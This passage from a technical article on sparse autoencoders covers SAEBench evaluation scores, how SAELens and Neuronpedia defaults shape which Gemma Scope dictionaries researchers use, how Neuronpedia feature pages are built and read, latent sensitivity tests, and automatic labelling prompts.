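| Unlearning | Can suppressing latents remove biology knowledge but keep other knowledge? |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Can removing latents stop a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute? |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Does removing one class's latents affect only the classifier for that class? |

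Earlier work had mostly judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with infinitely many latents could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, by having a separate latent for each, and still reveal nothing about the model.

Feature absorption is a subtler result of rewarding sparsity. Pigs are mammals, so an SAE with latents for "pig" and "mammal" would activate both on words that mean "pig". It can use one fewer active latent by including the mammal direction in the pig latent and leaving the mammal latent off. The mammal latent then activates on mammals except pigs. It may still look like an ordinary mammal latent on its feature page, because the examples show where it is active but not where it is unexpectedly inactive.

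SCR tests whether an SAE separates two concepts that occur together. In one version, a classifier learns to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it also learns to rely on gender. The test removes the latents most closely connected with gender and measures the classifier's accuracy A on a balanced set of people:

`SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_ideal − A_before)`

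A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 1 means removing the latents closed the whole gap, and a score of 0 means it made no difference. A dictionary's score depends on the test and on the number of latents removed. For the layer 12 dictionary with 16,384 latents, Neuronpedia lists SCR scores of 0.13 for two removed latents, 0.41 for 50 and 0.34 for 500. Removing more latents eventually damages information that the classifier needs. The same dictionary's TPP score keeps rising, from 0.06 for 20 latents to 0.39 for 500.

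The same is true of sparse probing. A probe using one latent from this dictionary was 76% accurate on average, compared with 65% for a probe using one number from the original activation. With 50 of each, the gap narrowed to 95% versus 92%. The dictionary was therefore most useful for finding a single unit that represents a concept, and much less useful when a probe could combine many numbers.

The ranking of architectures also changed with the task. At commonly used L0s, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests, including absorption and SCR. These SAEs learn a small dictionary inside a larger one, which helps them keep general concepts such as "mammal" as well as specific ones. But their reconstructions were worse than those of TopK and its variant BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens. Plain ReLU SAEs were among the weakest overall,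 but wide ones with an L0 above 200 did best when a probe could use only one latent.

A Matryoshka dictionary is a reasonable first choice for isolating or removing a concept, and TopK or BatchTopK for replacing activations accurately. But the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and demographic groups less clearly. In a study that Lieberum and colleagues summarise, human raters found latents from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs about equally interpretable. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), recommends particular architectures for different layers, such as Gated or TopK for the early residual stream, but only as heuristics.

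Training details can change a ranking too. In the first version of SAEBench, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than others. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most. They now think the original result was due to many dead latents, which never activate. A score is therefore better evidence about a particular trained dictionary than about its architecture. Karvonen and colleagues also advise against combining the eight scores into one, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

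### How defaults narrow the choice

A user who doesn't want to compare L0s can choose a "canonical" entry. The term appears on SAELens' front page without a definition, and the changelog entry that introduced it reads only "add canonical saes", so neither makes clear whether these entries are officially recommended, as the name suggests.

The maintainers may have chosen each canonical version by taking the one with an L0 closest to 100. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the repository with the original files, contains versions of the million-latent layer 12 dictionary with L0s of 19, 26, 58, 107 and 207, among others. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-1m* uses the one with 107, which fits this rule if Neuronpedia hosts the canonical versions, as it appears to do for the 16,384-latent dictionary. L0s could still vary under this rule, because the choice depends on the versions available.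 Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-9b · 0-gemmascope-res-131k*, for example, uses a dictionary with an L0 of 41. Differences between canonical entries across layers or widths may therefore partly reflect differences in L0.

The documentation narrows the choice further. Both loading examples on SAELens' front page use the canonical 16,384-latent dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The sample code on Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page uses Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries as its example, although the page is for a Gemma 3 suite. The Neuronpedia demo uses a different dictionary, from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 71, according to Lieberum and colleagues' model card for Gemma Scope. Google PAIR included the same demo in its introduction for lay readers.

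Some tools offered no alternative to the default. In late May 2025 Neuronpedia began to produce attribution graphs on demand. These diagrams show which latents influenced one another, and the model's next token, on a given prompt. Lin (2025) wrote in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* in mid-June that the service supported only Gemma 2 2B, with Gemma Scope's transcoders, though he planned to add other models. Users had already made almost 5,000 graphs. They could upload graphs of other models, but had to produce them with their own code and computers.

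A model with good support also attracts more releases. By late 2025, Neuronpedia's page for *gemma-2-2b* listed four: Gemma Scope, Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs, a set of transcoders and a set of Temporal SAEs. The page for the previous generation, *gemma-2b*, has one release, by Bloom. It is now unlisted, and users can't test their own text on it.

### Which dictionaries researchers used

In some studies, the choice of model or layers depended partly on which SAEs were available. *Many Are My Names* used Gemma 3 4B partly because it was among the newest models with official SAEs. The researchers wanted dictionaries with 65k latents and a medium L0, which existed for four layers, and used three of them. *RepBench* (2026) looked for latents that represent capabilities measured by benchmarks. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope offered 16k dictionaries at only three of 42 layers. The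 middle one, at layer 20, gave the best results, but the researchers couldn't use Gemma Scope to check whether layer 15 or 25 would have been better.

Missing dictionaries also limit comparisons. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) compares a new type of SAE against SAEBench and Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12, but at layer 20 only Gemma Scope was available for comparison with its 16k dictionaries.

Other researchers used the popular dictionaries because they were popular. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which tested labels across languages and scripts, deliberately used standard dictionaries, mainly Gemma Scope 2, to examine "the interpretability stack practitioners actually use". *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used the canonical layer 12 dictionary as a reference for an entirely different method. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*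 (2025) used canonical dictionaries for the last layers of two Gemma 2 models and one dictionary from Llama Scope. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, used dictionaries of two widths from Gemma Scope 2.

Several studies covered more than one suite. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a method for writing labels and includes latents from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) covers seven models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares families of dictionaries, partly to separate the effects of dictionary training from those of the model.

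Many researchers still trained their own dictionaries. *ScopeSAE* (2026) used only new ones, trained on Llama 3.2 1B. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested 108 SAEBench dictionaries and trained hundreds more with SAELens, on three models from different families. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) trained five types of SAE and compared them with Gemma Scope.

Together with the studies discussed earlier, this makes a sample of 17 papers from February 2025 to November 2026:

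| Paper | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 | Llama Scope | Bloom's GPT-2 | SAEBench | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* | ✓ | | | | | |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* | ✓ | | | | | ✓ |
| Karvonen and colleagues | ✓ | | | | | ✓ |
| *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| *Sparse but Wrong* | | | | | | ✓ |
| *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* | ✓ | | | | | |
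| *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| *SAEExplainer* | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| *RepBench* | ✓ | | | | | |
| *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| *Many Are My Names* | | ✓ | | | | |
| *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* | | ✓ | | | | |
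| *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* | | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| *ScopeSAE* | | | | | | ✓ |
| *Shaped SAEs* | ✓ | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* | ✓ | | | | | ✓ |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

At least 14 of the 17 papers used one of the two Gemma Scope suites, but the sample came mostly from searches for Gemma Scope by name, so this proportion can't be generalized to all SAE research. Download and citation counts would also be imperfect measures of use, because a download may come from an automated test or a student exercise, and a paper can cite a suite without loading it. None of these counts can show what researchers would have used with a different catalogue.

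The sample is more informative about choices within the Gemma Scope suites. At least 11 of the 14 papers used dictionaries with about 16,000 latents, the smallest width, though some also used larger ones. Google DeepMind recommends 262k latents for most people who want to find or steer behaviours with Gemma Scope 2. At least seven of the 17 papers studied layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, which SAEBench and Gemma Scope's full series of widths both cover.

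The canonical entries seem to have had less influence. Only two of the papers clearly relied on them, and researchers with a particular question often used other dictionaries. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* used dictionaries with L0s of 10 to 20, then checked whether other L0s and widths changed the result. The two-dictionary experiment at layer 12 included one with an L0 of 41, about half that of the canonical version.

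Chanin and Garriga-Alonso examined the catalogue itself, so they didn't have to choose a sample of papers. They collected the L0s of all SAEs that were in both SAELens and Neuronpedia and had an L0 listed in SAELens. Most were below 100. If they are right about layer 12, and if other layers and models are similar, many published dictionaries contain mixed latents, and switching to another popular suite may not help. But their estimate of the correct L0 comes from their own analysis, and lower values did better for several purposes in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. The evidence that the catalogue offers a narrow range of L0s is therefore stronger than the evidence that the range is wrong.

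### Other reasons for the same choices

Gemma Scope would probably have been popular without SAELens or Neuronpedia. Before its release, studies of SAEs on modern models had usually covered the residual stream at a single layer, and some of the best-known SAEs were for private models. Gemma Scope covered every layer of two open models, and Google itself published the files and a tutorial. *Many Are My Names* attributed its choice to the existence of official SAEs rather than their listing on a particular website.

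Cost is another explanation. A 20-hour training run for one of Bloom's earlier GPT-2 dictionaries might have cost about $10, so most researchers could afford to make their own. Lieberum and colleagues used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations, which few academic groups could have repeated. A group could train a few dictionaries for one layer, as several in the sample did, but a study of every layer depended on dictionaries from a large publisher.

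Researchers also have a good reason to use the same dictionaries as others, because readers of a proposal for a new SAE or a better way to write labels will want a comparison with a familiar one. Teaching has a similar effect. Google DeepMind says that ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, used the original Gemma Scope and planned to switch to Gemma Scope 2. Its students will probably start their own projects with the dictionaries they already know.

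SAELens makes Gemma Scope easy to load, but it may even have reduced concentration, because it is also a training library. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* used it to train hundreds of new dictionaries. A place in the catalogue also doesn't guarantee much use. Neuronpedia's home page listed 35 releases in October 2026, most of which do not appear in the sample. It marked nine as featured, including both Gemma Scope suites and SAEBench, so the site may have reinforced the popularity of suites that were already well known.

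The evidence supports only the conclusion that the published dictionaries determined which layers, widths and L0s many researchers could study, and that the hubs made some of these much easier to use than others. It is unclear how much the hubs added to the effect of the publishers' decisions. A better test would compare similar suites added to the hubs at different times and measure whether use of each suite increased after it was added.

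A shared reference makes research easier to check. *SAEExplainer* identifies latents by their Neuronpedia names, such as `gemma-2-9b/12-gemmascope-res-16k/146`, so a reader can open the page and check the description. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* lists the exact SAELens names, which anyone can paste into the loading command. When researchers find a fault in a widely used dictionary, the discovery helps everyone who has worked with it.

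Researchers who use only one suite may mistake its peculiarities for properties of SAEs or of language models. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* gives an example with JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. On a measure of fidelity, the smaller Gemma Scope dictionaries scored 72 on average, and the paper's own JumpReLU dictionaries scored 95. On a measure of utilisation, the Gemma Scope dictionaries scored higher, at 96 against 68. The model and the type of SAE were the same, so a result from Gemma Scope alone would have been a poor guide to JumpReLU SAEs in general. Repeating an experiment with a second suite, preferably from another publisher, is an easy way to detect such peculiarities.

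### Beyond sparse autoencoders

Six of Neuronpedia's nine featured releases in October 2026 were something other than SAE suites or SAE tests: the Jacobian lens, a browser for attention heads, natural language autoencoders, two releases for circuit tracing, and the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's activations for monitoring and stabilising its character. In November the site returned to individual neurons.

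One reason for the change is that SAEs had disappointed some researchers who worked on them. Karvonen and colleagues found that simpler methods beat SAEs on several SAEBench tasks. Neuronpedia's catalogue includes AxBench, a Stanford steering benchmark on which, according to its subtitle, "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, its interpretability team said it had already made fundamental SAE research a lower priority but hoped the suite would be useful to others.

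Another reason is that an SAE describes activations at only one place in a model, but many questions are about how the model gets from one step to the next. According to Google's technical paper, Gemma Scope 2 includes multi-layer models so that researchers can study circuits across layers. Circuit tracing on Neuronpedia serves the same purpose.

New models also appear faster than full suites of dictionaries. Neither Gemma Scope suite covers Gemma 4, so *RepBench* used the Jacobian lens for those models. It fitted a separate lens for each model, from three depths to the end of the residual stream. This took some work, but did not require training a dictionary or choosing its width and L0.

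Neurons and attention heads require even less preparation because they are parts of the model itself. Unlike latents, they are the same for every researcher, but neurons are often polysemantic. Users of natural language autoencoders have no latent to look up and must judge whether each sentence faithfully describes the activation.

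## How a feature page is built and how to read it

A loaded SAE identifies its active latents only by number, so a researcher who wants to know what latent 7488 responds to usually opens its page on Neuronpedia. Nearly everything on the page comes from one run of the model over a fixed collection of text, the corpus. The page therefore covers only the latent's behavior on that text, and shows only a small part of that behavior.

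### From corpus to page

Neuronpedia's pages come from SAEDashboard, a program by Decode Research. PyPI's *SAEDashboard* describes it as an extension of SAE Vis, Callum McDougall's reproduction of Anthropic's dashboards. According to the announcement *SAE-VIS*, SAE Vis could also list the latents most active on a given prompt. McDougall (2024) wrote in *SAE Visualizer* that he would no longer actively maintain SAE Vis and suggested SAELens as an alternative.

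SAEDashboard builds a page in five steps:

1. It cuts the corpus into passages of equal length, often 128 tokens, which Neuronpedia calls prompts.
2. It runs the model on the passages and reads the activations at the SAE's hook point.
3. It applies the SAE's encoder, which gives every latent a value on every token.
4. For each latent, it keeps the passages with the highest values, sorts the nonzero values into a histogram and computes the density, the share of tokens on which the latent is active.
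5. It multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to find the tokens that the direction makes more or less likely.

Keeping every value would be impractical. The corpus for the layer 12 dictionary has about 4.7 million tokens, so the dictionary's 16,384 latents would produce 77 billion values, or 309 GB at 32 bits each. The program therefore processes the latents in batches. Neuronpedia's README, in a copy kept by Ecosyste.ms, recommends batches of 128 latents, which produce 2.4 GB of values each. It also recommends using text similar to the model's training data, and estimates that a run takes between half an hour and a few hours. Anyone can run the program on an SAE that SAELens can load, but they must contact the team to have the results uploaded to Neuronpedia's shared storage.

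### One page, panel by panel

Neuronpedia's page for latent 7488 of the layer 12 dictionary has these main parts:

| Panel | Content for latent 7488 | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | "the presence of JSON-like structures or formatting in data" | A language model's summary of some examples | Whether the summary is correct |
| Configuration | 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens from the Pile | Which SAE and corpus produced the page | How the latent behaves on other text |
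| Negative and positive logits | From −0.68 to 1.74 | The direction's immediate effect on the next token | Its effect through later layers |
| Density and histogram | Active on 0.077% of tokens | How often and how strongly the latent is active | Whether weak and strong activations mean the same thing |
| Top activations | Passages with the active tokens highlighted | What activates the latent most | Similar passages that leave it inactive |
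| Top features by cosine similarity | Other latents in the same dictionary | Which directions are close to this one | Whether those latents are active on the same text |
| Test and Steer | Fields for the user's own text | How the latent or the model reacts to that text | How typical the reaction is |

JSON is a format for structured data that uses braces, quotation marks and colons. GPT-4o mini wrote the label at the request of an automatic account, and the page has no score for it. Users can vote for a label or add their own, so a latent may have several. For one GPT-2 latent, the stored example in Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* includes "skipped the vote altogether". That latent has three labels on Neuronpedia, ranging from "phrases indicating complete exclusion or abandonment" to "altogether". The label is therefore best treated as a suggestion to compare with the other panels.

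For latent 7488, the configuration panel lists the architecture as `jumprelu` but the activation function as `relu`. The architecture is the reliable entry, because Gemma Scope's SAEs use a threshold for each latent. The panel also gives a context size of 1,024 tokens, but the dashboard's passages have only 128. If a latent responds to something 300 tokens earlier, these passages are too short to show it.

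The logits are the model's scores for each possible next token, before it converts them into probabilities. The panel estimates the effect of a latent with direction d on token t as

`effect = d · u_t`

where u_t is the token's vector in the output matrix. In the toy dictionary, the French latent had the direction (0, 1). If the output vector for "Paris" were (0.2, 0.9) and the one for "goal" were (−0.7, −0.1), the latent's effects would be 0.9 and −0.1. This is the effect per unit of activation. The calculation treats the direction as if it went straight to the output, but thirteen more layers follow layer 12 in Gemma 2 2B, and they can strengthen, cancel or redirect it.

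This panel is much more useful for some latents than for others, as two connected with dashboards show. At layer 9 of one model, Neuronpedia lists a latent whose ten most raised tokens are all forms of "dashboard" or "dash", with effects up to 2.17, while no token falls by more than 0.36. This makes the latent's role fairly clear. The other latent, at layer 40 of the Gemma 3 27B chat model, has the Neuronpedia label "dashboard development. managed dashboard projects". Its most raised tokens include "VIDED", "tidy" and the Korean word for clothes, all at 0.41 or less. These tokens neither support nor refute the label, since the latent may act mainly through later layers.

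The top logits can seem to contradict a latent's label. The examples show the latent's input and the logits show its output, and the two need not match. For example, Neuronpedia labels a latent at layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B "scoring", but "scoring" is also the token it lowers most, at −0.96. The latent probably recognises the word once it has appeared, when the same word is unlikely to come next. It belongs to a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but has latents that can affect several layers. Similarly, the latent labelled "documentation links and related topics" lowers "documentation" and raises "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", which are common headings in documentation. Its page, like some other Gemma Scope 2 pages, shows negative values without a minus sign.

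Density is easier to interpret when compared with the dictionary's average. The average here is about half a percent, so latent 7488, at 0.077%, is active about a sixth as often as the average latent. The histogram shows how strong the activations were, so a reader can see whether the strongest examples are typical or exceptional.

Some pages have two more panels, which connect the latent to individual positions in the activation vector. "Neuron Alignment" lists the largest entries in the latent's direction. For one latent that raises "list" and "set", Neuronpedia gives the largest entry as 0.27, only 1.6% of the sum of all entries' absolute values, so the direction is spread over many positions. "Correlated Neurons" lists positions whose values tend to rise and fall with the latent's. For the same latent, the highest correlation is also 0.27, so no single position would be a good substitute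 for it.

### How much text stands behind a page

The corpora differ greatly in size. The cross-layer transcoder's pages use 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens, which gives 2,097,152 tokens. A latent active on 0.006% of tokens would be active about 126 times in such a corpus, and one active on one token in a million only about twice. Neuronpedia used a corpus 48 times as large for an SAE for the base version of Gemma 3 27B:

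| Pages for | Prompts × length | Tokens | Activations at 0.006% | Activations at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer transcoder | 16,384 × 128 | 2,097,152 | 126 | 2 |
| Gemma 2B, layer 10 | 24,576 × 128 | 3,145,728 | 189 | 3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 36,864 × 128 | 4,718,592 | 283 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 27B base, layer 16 | 392,802 × 256 | 100,557,312 | 6,033 | 101 |
| Gemma 3 27B chat, layer 40 | 238,145 × 512 | 121,930,240 | 7,316 | 122 |

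With two examples, a reader can easily mistake a coincidence for a pattern. If both came from articles about sailing, the latent would look like a sailing latent even if it responded to something else in those sentences. A latent that is active on one token in a million might also never activate in the smallest corpus. The chance of this would be 12% (e^−2.1) if activations were independent, but it is probably higher because activations tend to cluster in the same passages. Clustering also means that 126 activations may come from far fewer than 126 passages.

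Because densities are rounded, a latent listed at 0.000% may still activate. The layer 40 latent labelled "dashboard development" has this listed density, which covers anything below 0.0005%, or up to about 600 activations in a corpus of 122 million tokens.

### Getting the data, and pages that seem empty

Every page has a machine-readable version in JSON, which is useful for studying many latents or checking an odd page. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the user only has to insert `/api/feature/` after the site's name in the page's address. For latent 7488 the path becomes:

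`/api/feature/gemma-2-2b/12-gemmascope-res-16k/7488`

A feature page opens in a browser, and a program can request it in the same way. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* directs users who want whole dictionaries to bulk files, partly to reduce load on the server. These files cover only some SAEs, but the team offers to export others on request, usually within 48 hours. Users who run their own copy of the site can import the files through an administration panel. The panel doesn't check whether a download is complete, so the README advises starting with one SAE and checking the result.

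Even the bulk files contain only a selection of activations, so a researcher who needs every activation has to run the SAE. The data that Lin released in March 2025 held about 50 activations per latent on average, while latent 7488 was active on about 3,600 tokens of its corpus.

The JSON version also helps when a page shows the message "No Known Activations". The message is probably a placeholder that stays until the examples load. It appears on the page for latent 7488 next to a density that implies thousands of activations, and GPT-4o mini labelled that latent using a method that takes tokens and their activations as input, so examples must have existed. The "scoring" latent has the same message and a density of 0.023%, which corresponds to about 480 activations. If the message persists, the JSON version should show whether Neuronpedia has recorded activations for the latent.

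Pages that are probably empty look different. For latent 2 of Bloom's layer 10 dictionary for Gemma 2B, Neuronpedia has no label, logits or density. The page shows the message "This feature has no known activations" and a "Show Anyway" button. The page for latent 8 of the layer 0 dictionary for the same model shows the same message. Such a latent may be dead, or it may activate too rarely to show up in the corpus.

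### Why the strongest examples mislead

The top-activating examples are the most informative part of most pages, but they come only from the high end of the histogram. A latent might be strongly active on JSON and weakly active on any text with braces, such as mathematics and code. If the weak activations are much more common, most of the latent's activations are on text without JSON, even though every top example contains it. Some dashboards reduce this problem by also showing examples from lower ranges. Stanford NLP's *Concept*, a page for a latent about places, groups these passages under "Subsample Interval" headings.

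The examples also depend on the corpus. The Pile contains web pages, books, code and scientific papers, but few conversations with AI assistants, so a latent for refusing a user's request might have weak or unrelated top examples. For the layer 40 dictionary of the Gemma 3 27B chat model, Neuronpedia used two collections of chatbot conversations instead. A latent can seem to mean different things in two corpora without either set of examples being wrong.

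The third problem is that the top examples do not show which similar texts do not activate the latent, such as texts about pigs for the mammal latent. Every top example may be about neuroscience even if the latent is inactive on most neuroscience texts. A latent's sensitivity is the share of relevant texts on which it is active.

Anthropic's researchers tested this in July 2024 with latents they had previously presented as examples of clear concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant each of four concepts was to 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, and reported the results in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to test. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were inactive on most snippets where their concept was present, even highly relevant ones. For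 example, the brain science latent was inactive on a passage about why nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue, which Claude had rated 10 out of 10 for relevance.

Where these latents were inactive, others were often active, including one that responded near the word "brain". The concept may therefore be spread over a group of latents, each covering some of its uses. But the researchers could not explain all the clear instances this way, and thought the dictionary might have missed part of what the model had learned.

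### Measuring sensitivity without a label

When a latent fails a test against a named concept, the name may be at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided using names. They searched 2 million tokens for texts that activated each latent and kept 15 short excerpts, ten of the strongest and five sampled with a preference for stronger activations. They showed these to GPT-4.1 mini and asked for new texts with the same characteristics. They measured sensitivity as the share of ten new texts that activated the latent. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

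Their main test used the canonical million-latent dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 latents sampled, 2,061 met the conditions for the test, and most of these had high sensitivity. But some latents failed even though they seemed easy to interpret. Among the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's automated interpretability test:

| Sensitivity | Latents | Share of the 1,347 |
|---|---|---|
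| 0.5 or less | 82 | 6.1% |
| 0.2 or less | 23 | 1.7% |
| 0 | 8 | 0.6% |

The correlation between the two measures was only 0.24, so a good interpretability score is weak evidence of high sensitivity.

A low result could also mean that GPT-4.1 mini had written unsuitable texts. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with examples that had activated it. The annotators, who included at least one of the researchers, did not know which kind of text they were judging. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 real activating texts, and rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. Most failures therefore seem to be due to the latents, not the texts. The method is slightly biased, because texts in which the expected trigger came near the beginning failed more often. This may explain three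 of the eight latents with a sensitivity of 0.

Wider dictionaries had lower sensitivity. At layer 12, the average was 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. At a given width, sensitivity was higher in dictionaries with a higher L0. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven SAE architectures that Tian and colleagues took from SAEBench, including Matryoshka SAEs.

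These averages are much higher than Anthropic's results would suggest, but the two tests measured different things. Tian and colleagues tested whether a latent responds to close imitations of its own examples, while Anthropic's researchers tested whether it responds to a broad concept in ordinary text. A latent whose examples are all abstracts of brain-imaging studies may pass the first test by responding to every new abstract of that kind, yet fail the second by missing most text about neuroscience.

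Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples, and those that stayed active on fewer than 90% of their own excerpts once these were cut to ten tokens on either side of the active one. The second rule excluded 51% of the latents evaluated at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of a million, so the share of insensitive latents in a whole dictionary could differ considerably from 6%. These exclusions also show that a short excerpt often lacks whatever activated the latent, so it is worth switching the display on Neuronpedia from "Snippet" to "Full" before deciding what the examples have in common.

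### Testing new text

The Test field on a feature page lets a reader look for the missing cases. The user enters a text, Neuronpedia's server runs the model and the SAE on it, and the page shows how active the latent is on each token. For latent 7488, useful tests would include:

- a short JSON record, which should activate the latent if the label is right;
- the same data in another format, such as XML or a table, to see whether the latent responds to structured data in general;
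- an ordinary sentence with braces and quotation marks, to see whether punctuation is enough;
- an English description of JSON, to separate the format from the topic.

The label is too narrow if the latent is active on the XML version. If the latent is inactive on the JSON record, the label may be too broad, or the latent may need more context. Putting a few words of introduction before the record makes missing context a less likely explanation, since Tian and colleagues saw failures near the beginning of texts. The result is easier to interpret when only one thing changes at a time.

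Neuronpedia users can also start with a passage of text and search for the latents most active on it, from the page for a whole SAE, such as the layer 16 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. One version of this search lists the top latents for each token and has a density threshold to filter out latents that are active very often. If a latent for JSON doesn't activate on a JSON record, the search may find another latent that does.

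Neither tool gives a reliable estimate of sensitivity, because users choose the texts and tend to stop after a few. A user can refute a label with one clear counterexample, but ten successes may only mean that the ten sentences were similar. Neuronpedia saves the results of searches but not of single tests, so a researcher who wants to report a test has to copy the text and values.

Live testing is not available for every model. When Neuronpedia added Gemma Scope 2, its *gemma-3-1b* page had dashboards for the 1B model but only a button to request inference, the service that runs the model on new text. Users can instead load the SAE with SAELens and run the same sentences locally.

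## How the automatic labels are written

GPT-4o mini labelled latent 7488 by receiving a prompt with some evidence about the latent and returning a phrase that described it as a latent for JSON. It did not have the latent's direction and could not test its answer on new text. A language model used this way is called an explainer. Its label depends heavily on the evidence in the prompt, and Neuronpedia has changed the prompt several times.

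### The method inherited from OpenAI

Neuronpedia took its first labelling method from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise the method in *Automated Interpretability*, the explainer receives a sequence of tokens with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Each line of the prompt contains one token, a tab and an activation. For a neuron that responds to dates, with invented numbers, part of the prompt might be:

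```
The      0
lease    0
ends     0
on       1
4        8
May      9
```

OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons, although the vast majority scored poorly on OpenAI's own test. It also warned that the explanations covered only what activates a neuron, not the neuron's effect on the rest of the model. A neuron that is active on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, but the explainer would be given the same tokens and activations in both cases.

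Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* uses this method with OpenAI's default prompts. Lin added newer explainers and context windows. The explainers have included GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Many of their labels are long, such as "terms and contexts related to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) or businesses".

The format is also wasteful, because every token needs its own line and number. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) reported that a more natural format improved the explanations and greatly reduced the computation needed. The research group EleutherAI keeps the text intact and marks only the active tokens, as in "The lease ends on <<4 May>>".

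### Adding evidence about the output

In May 2025 Lin added the top logits to the prompt, which gave the explainer some evidence about the latent's effect. The new version, Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, also told the explainer to be concise and leave out padding such as "phrases related to", but one of its labels still begins "this neuron activates for". Of 20 recent labels listed for the method, five indicate that the explainer found no clear pattern, including "gibberish/randomness" and "unclear". Such labels at least warn the reader, unlike a confident guess. All 20 came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and one layer of transcoders, so they don't show how common such labels are.

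A larger change followed in June with `np_max-act-logits`, an attempt to replicate the method Anthropic had used for its attribution graphs. This prompt gives the explainer four kinds of evidence:

- the token on which the latent is most active in each passage, here called the peak;
- the token immediately after each peak;
- the ten output tokens that the latent's direction raises most;
- about 24 tokens of text around each peak.

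One latent, whose label on Neuronpedia includes the explainer's notes, shows how these fit together. The evidence included:

| Peak | Next token | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | of | "The Importance of Being Earnest" |
| Everywhere | All | "Everything Everywhere All at Once" |
| Kill | a | "To Kill a Mockingbird" |
| Silence | of | "The Silence of the Lambs" |

Neither the peak tokens nor the tokens that follow them have much in common as words. The top logits included "of", "quiero" and "Sincerely", which the explainer could not connect to English titles. It found the pattern in the surrounding text and produced the label "famous titles and their continuation".

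The instructions for `np_max-act-logits` tell the explainer to try four approaches in order, according to *Not all features are created equal*, an article that proposes an alternative. If the peaks are all the same token, or share something specific, the explainer should answer with that. The next two approaches look for a pattern in the output. If the tokens after the peaks follow a pattern, the explainer should write "say" followed by the pattern. The last approach considers the wider text. To keep labels short, Lin included examples of good answers and of padding to avoid, and a program tidies the answer afterwards.

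### Three latents relabelled in June 2025

Lin illustrated the change with three latents from Gemma 2 2B's transcoders. The first, latent 5943 at layer 21, had the label "a mix of location names, political words, and parts of code". Its top ten logits on Neuronpedia are all for cities, from Nairobi at 0.91 to Atlanta at 0.81. With the new prompt, the label became "cities". Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote both labels, so the difference cannot be due to a better explainer model.

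The new label is clearer, but it describes the latent's output. A reader who takes "cities" to mean what activates the latent may be misled, because the latent is active on 3.2% of tokens and ordinary text probably mentions cities much less often. The clumsy old label may better describe what activates it.

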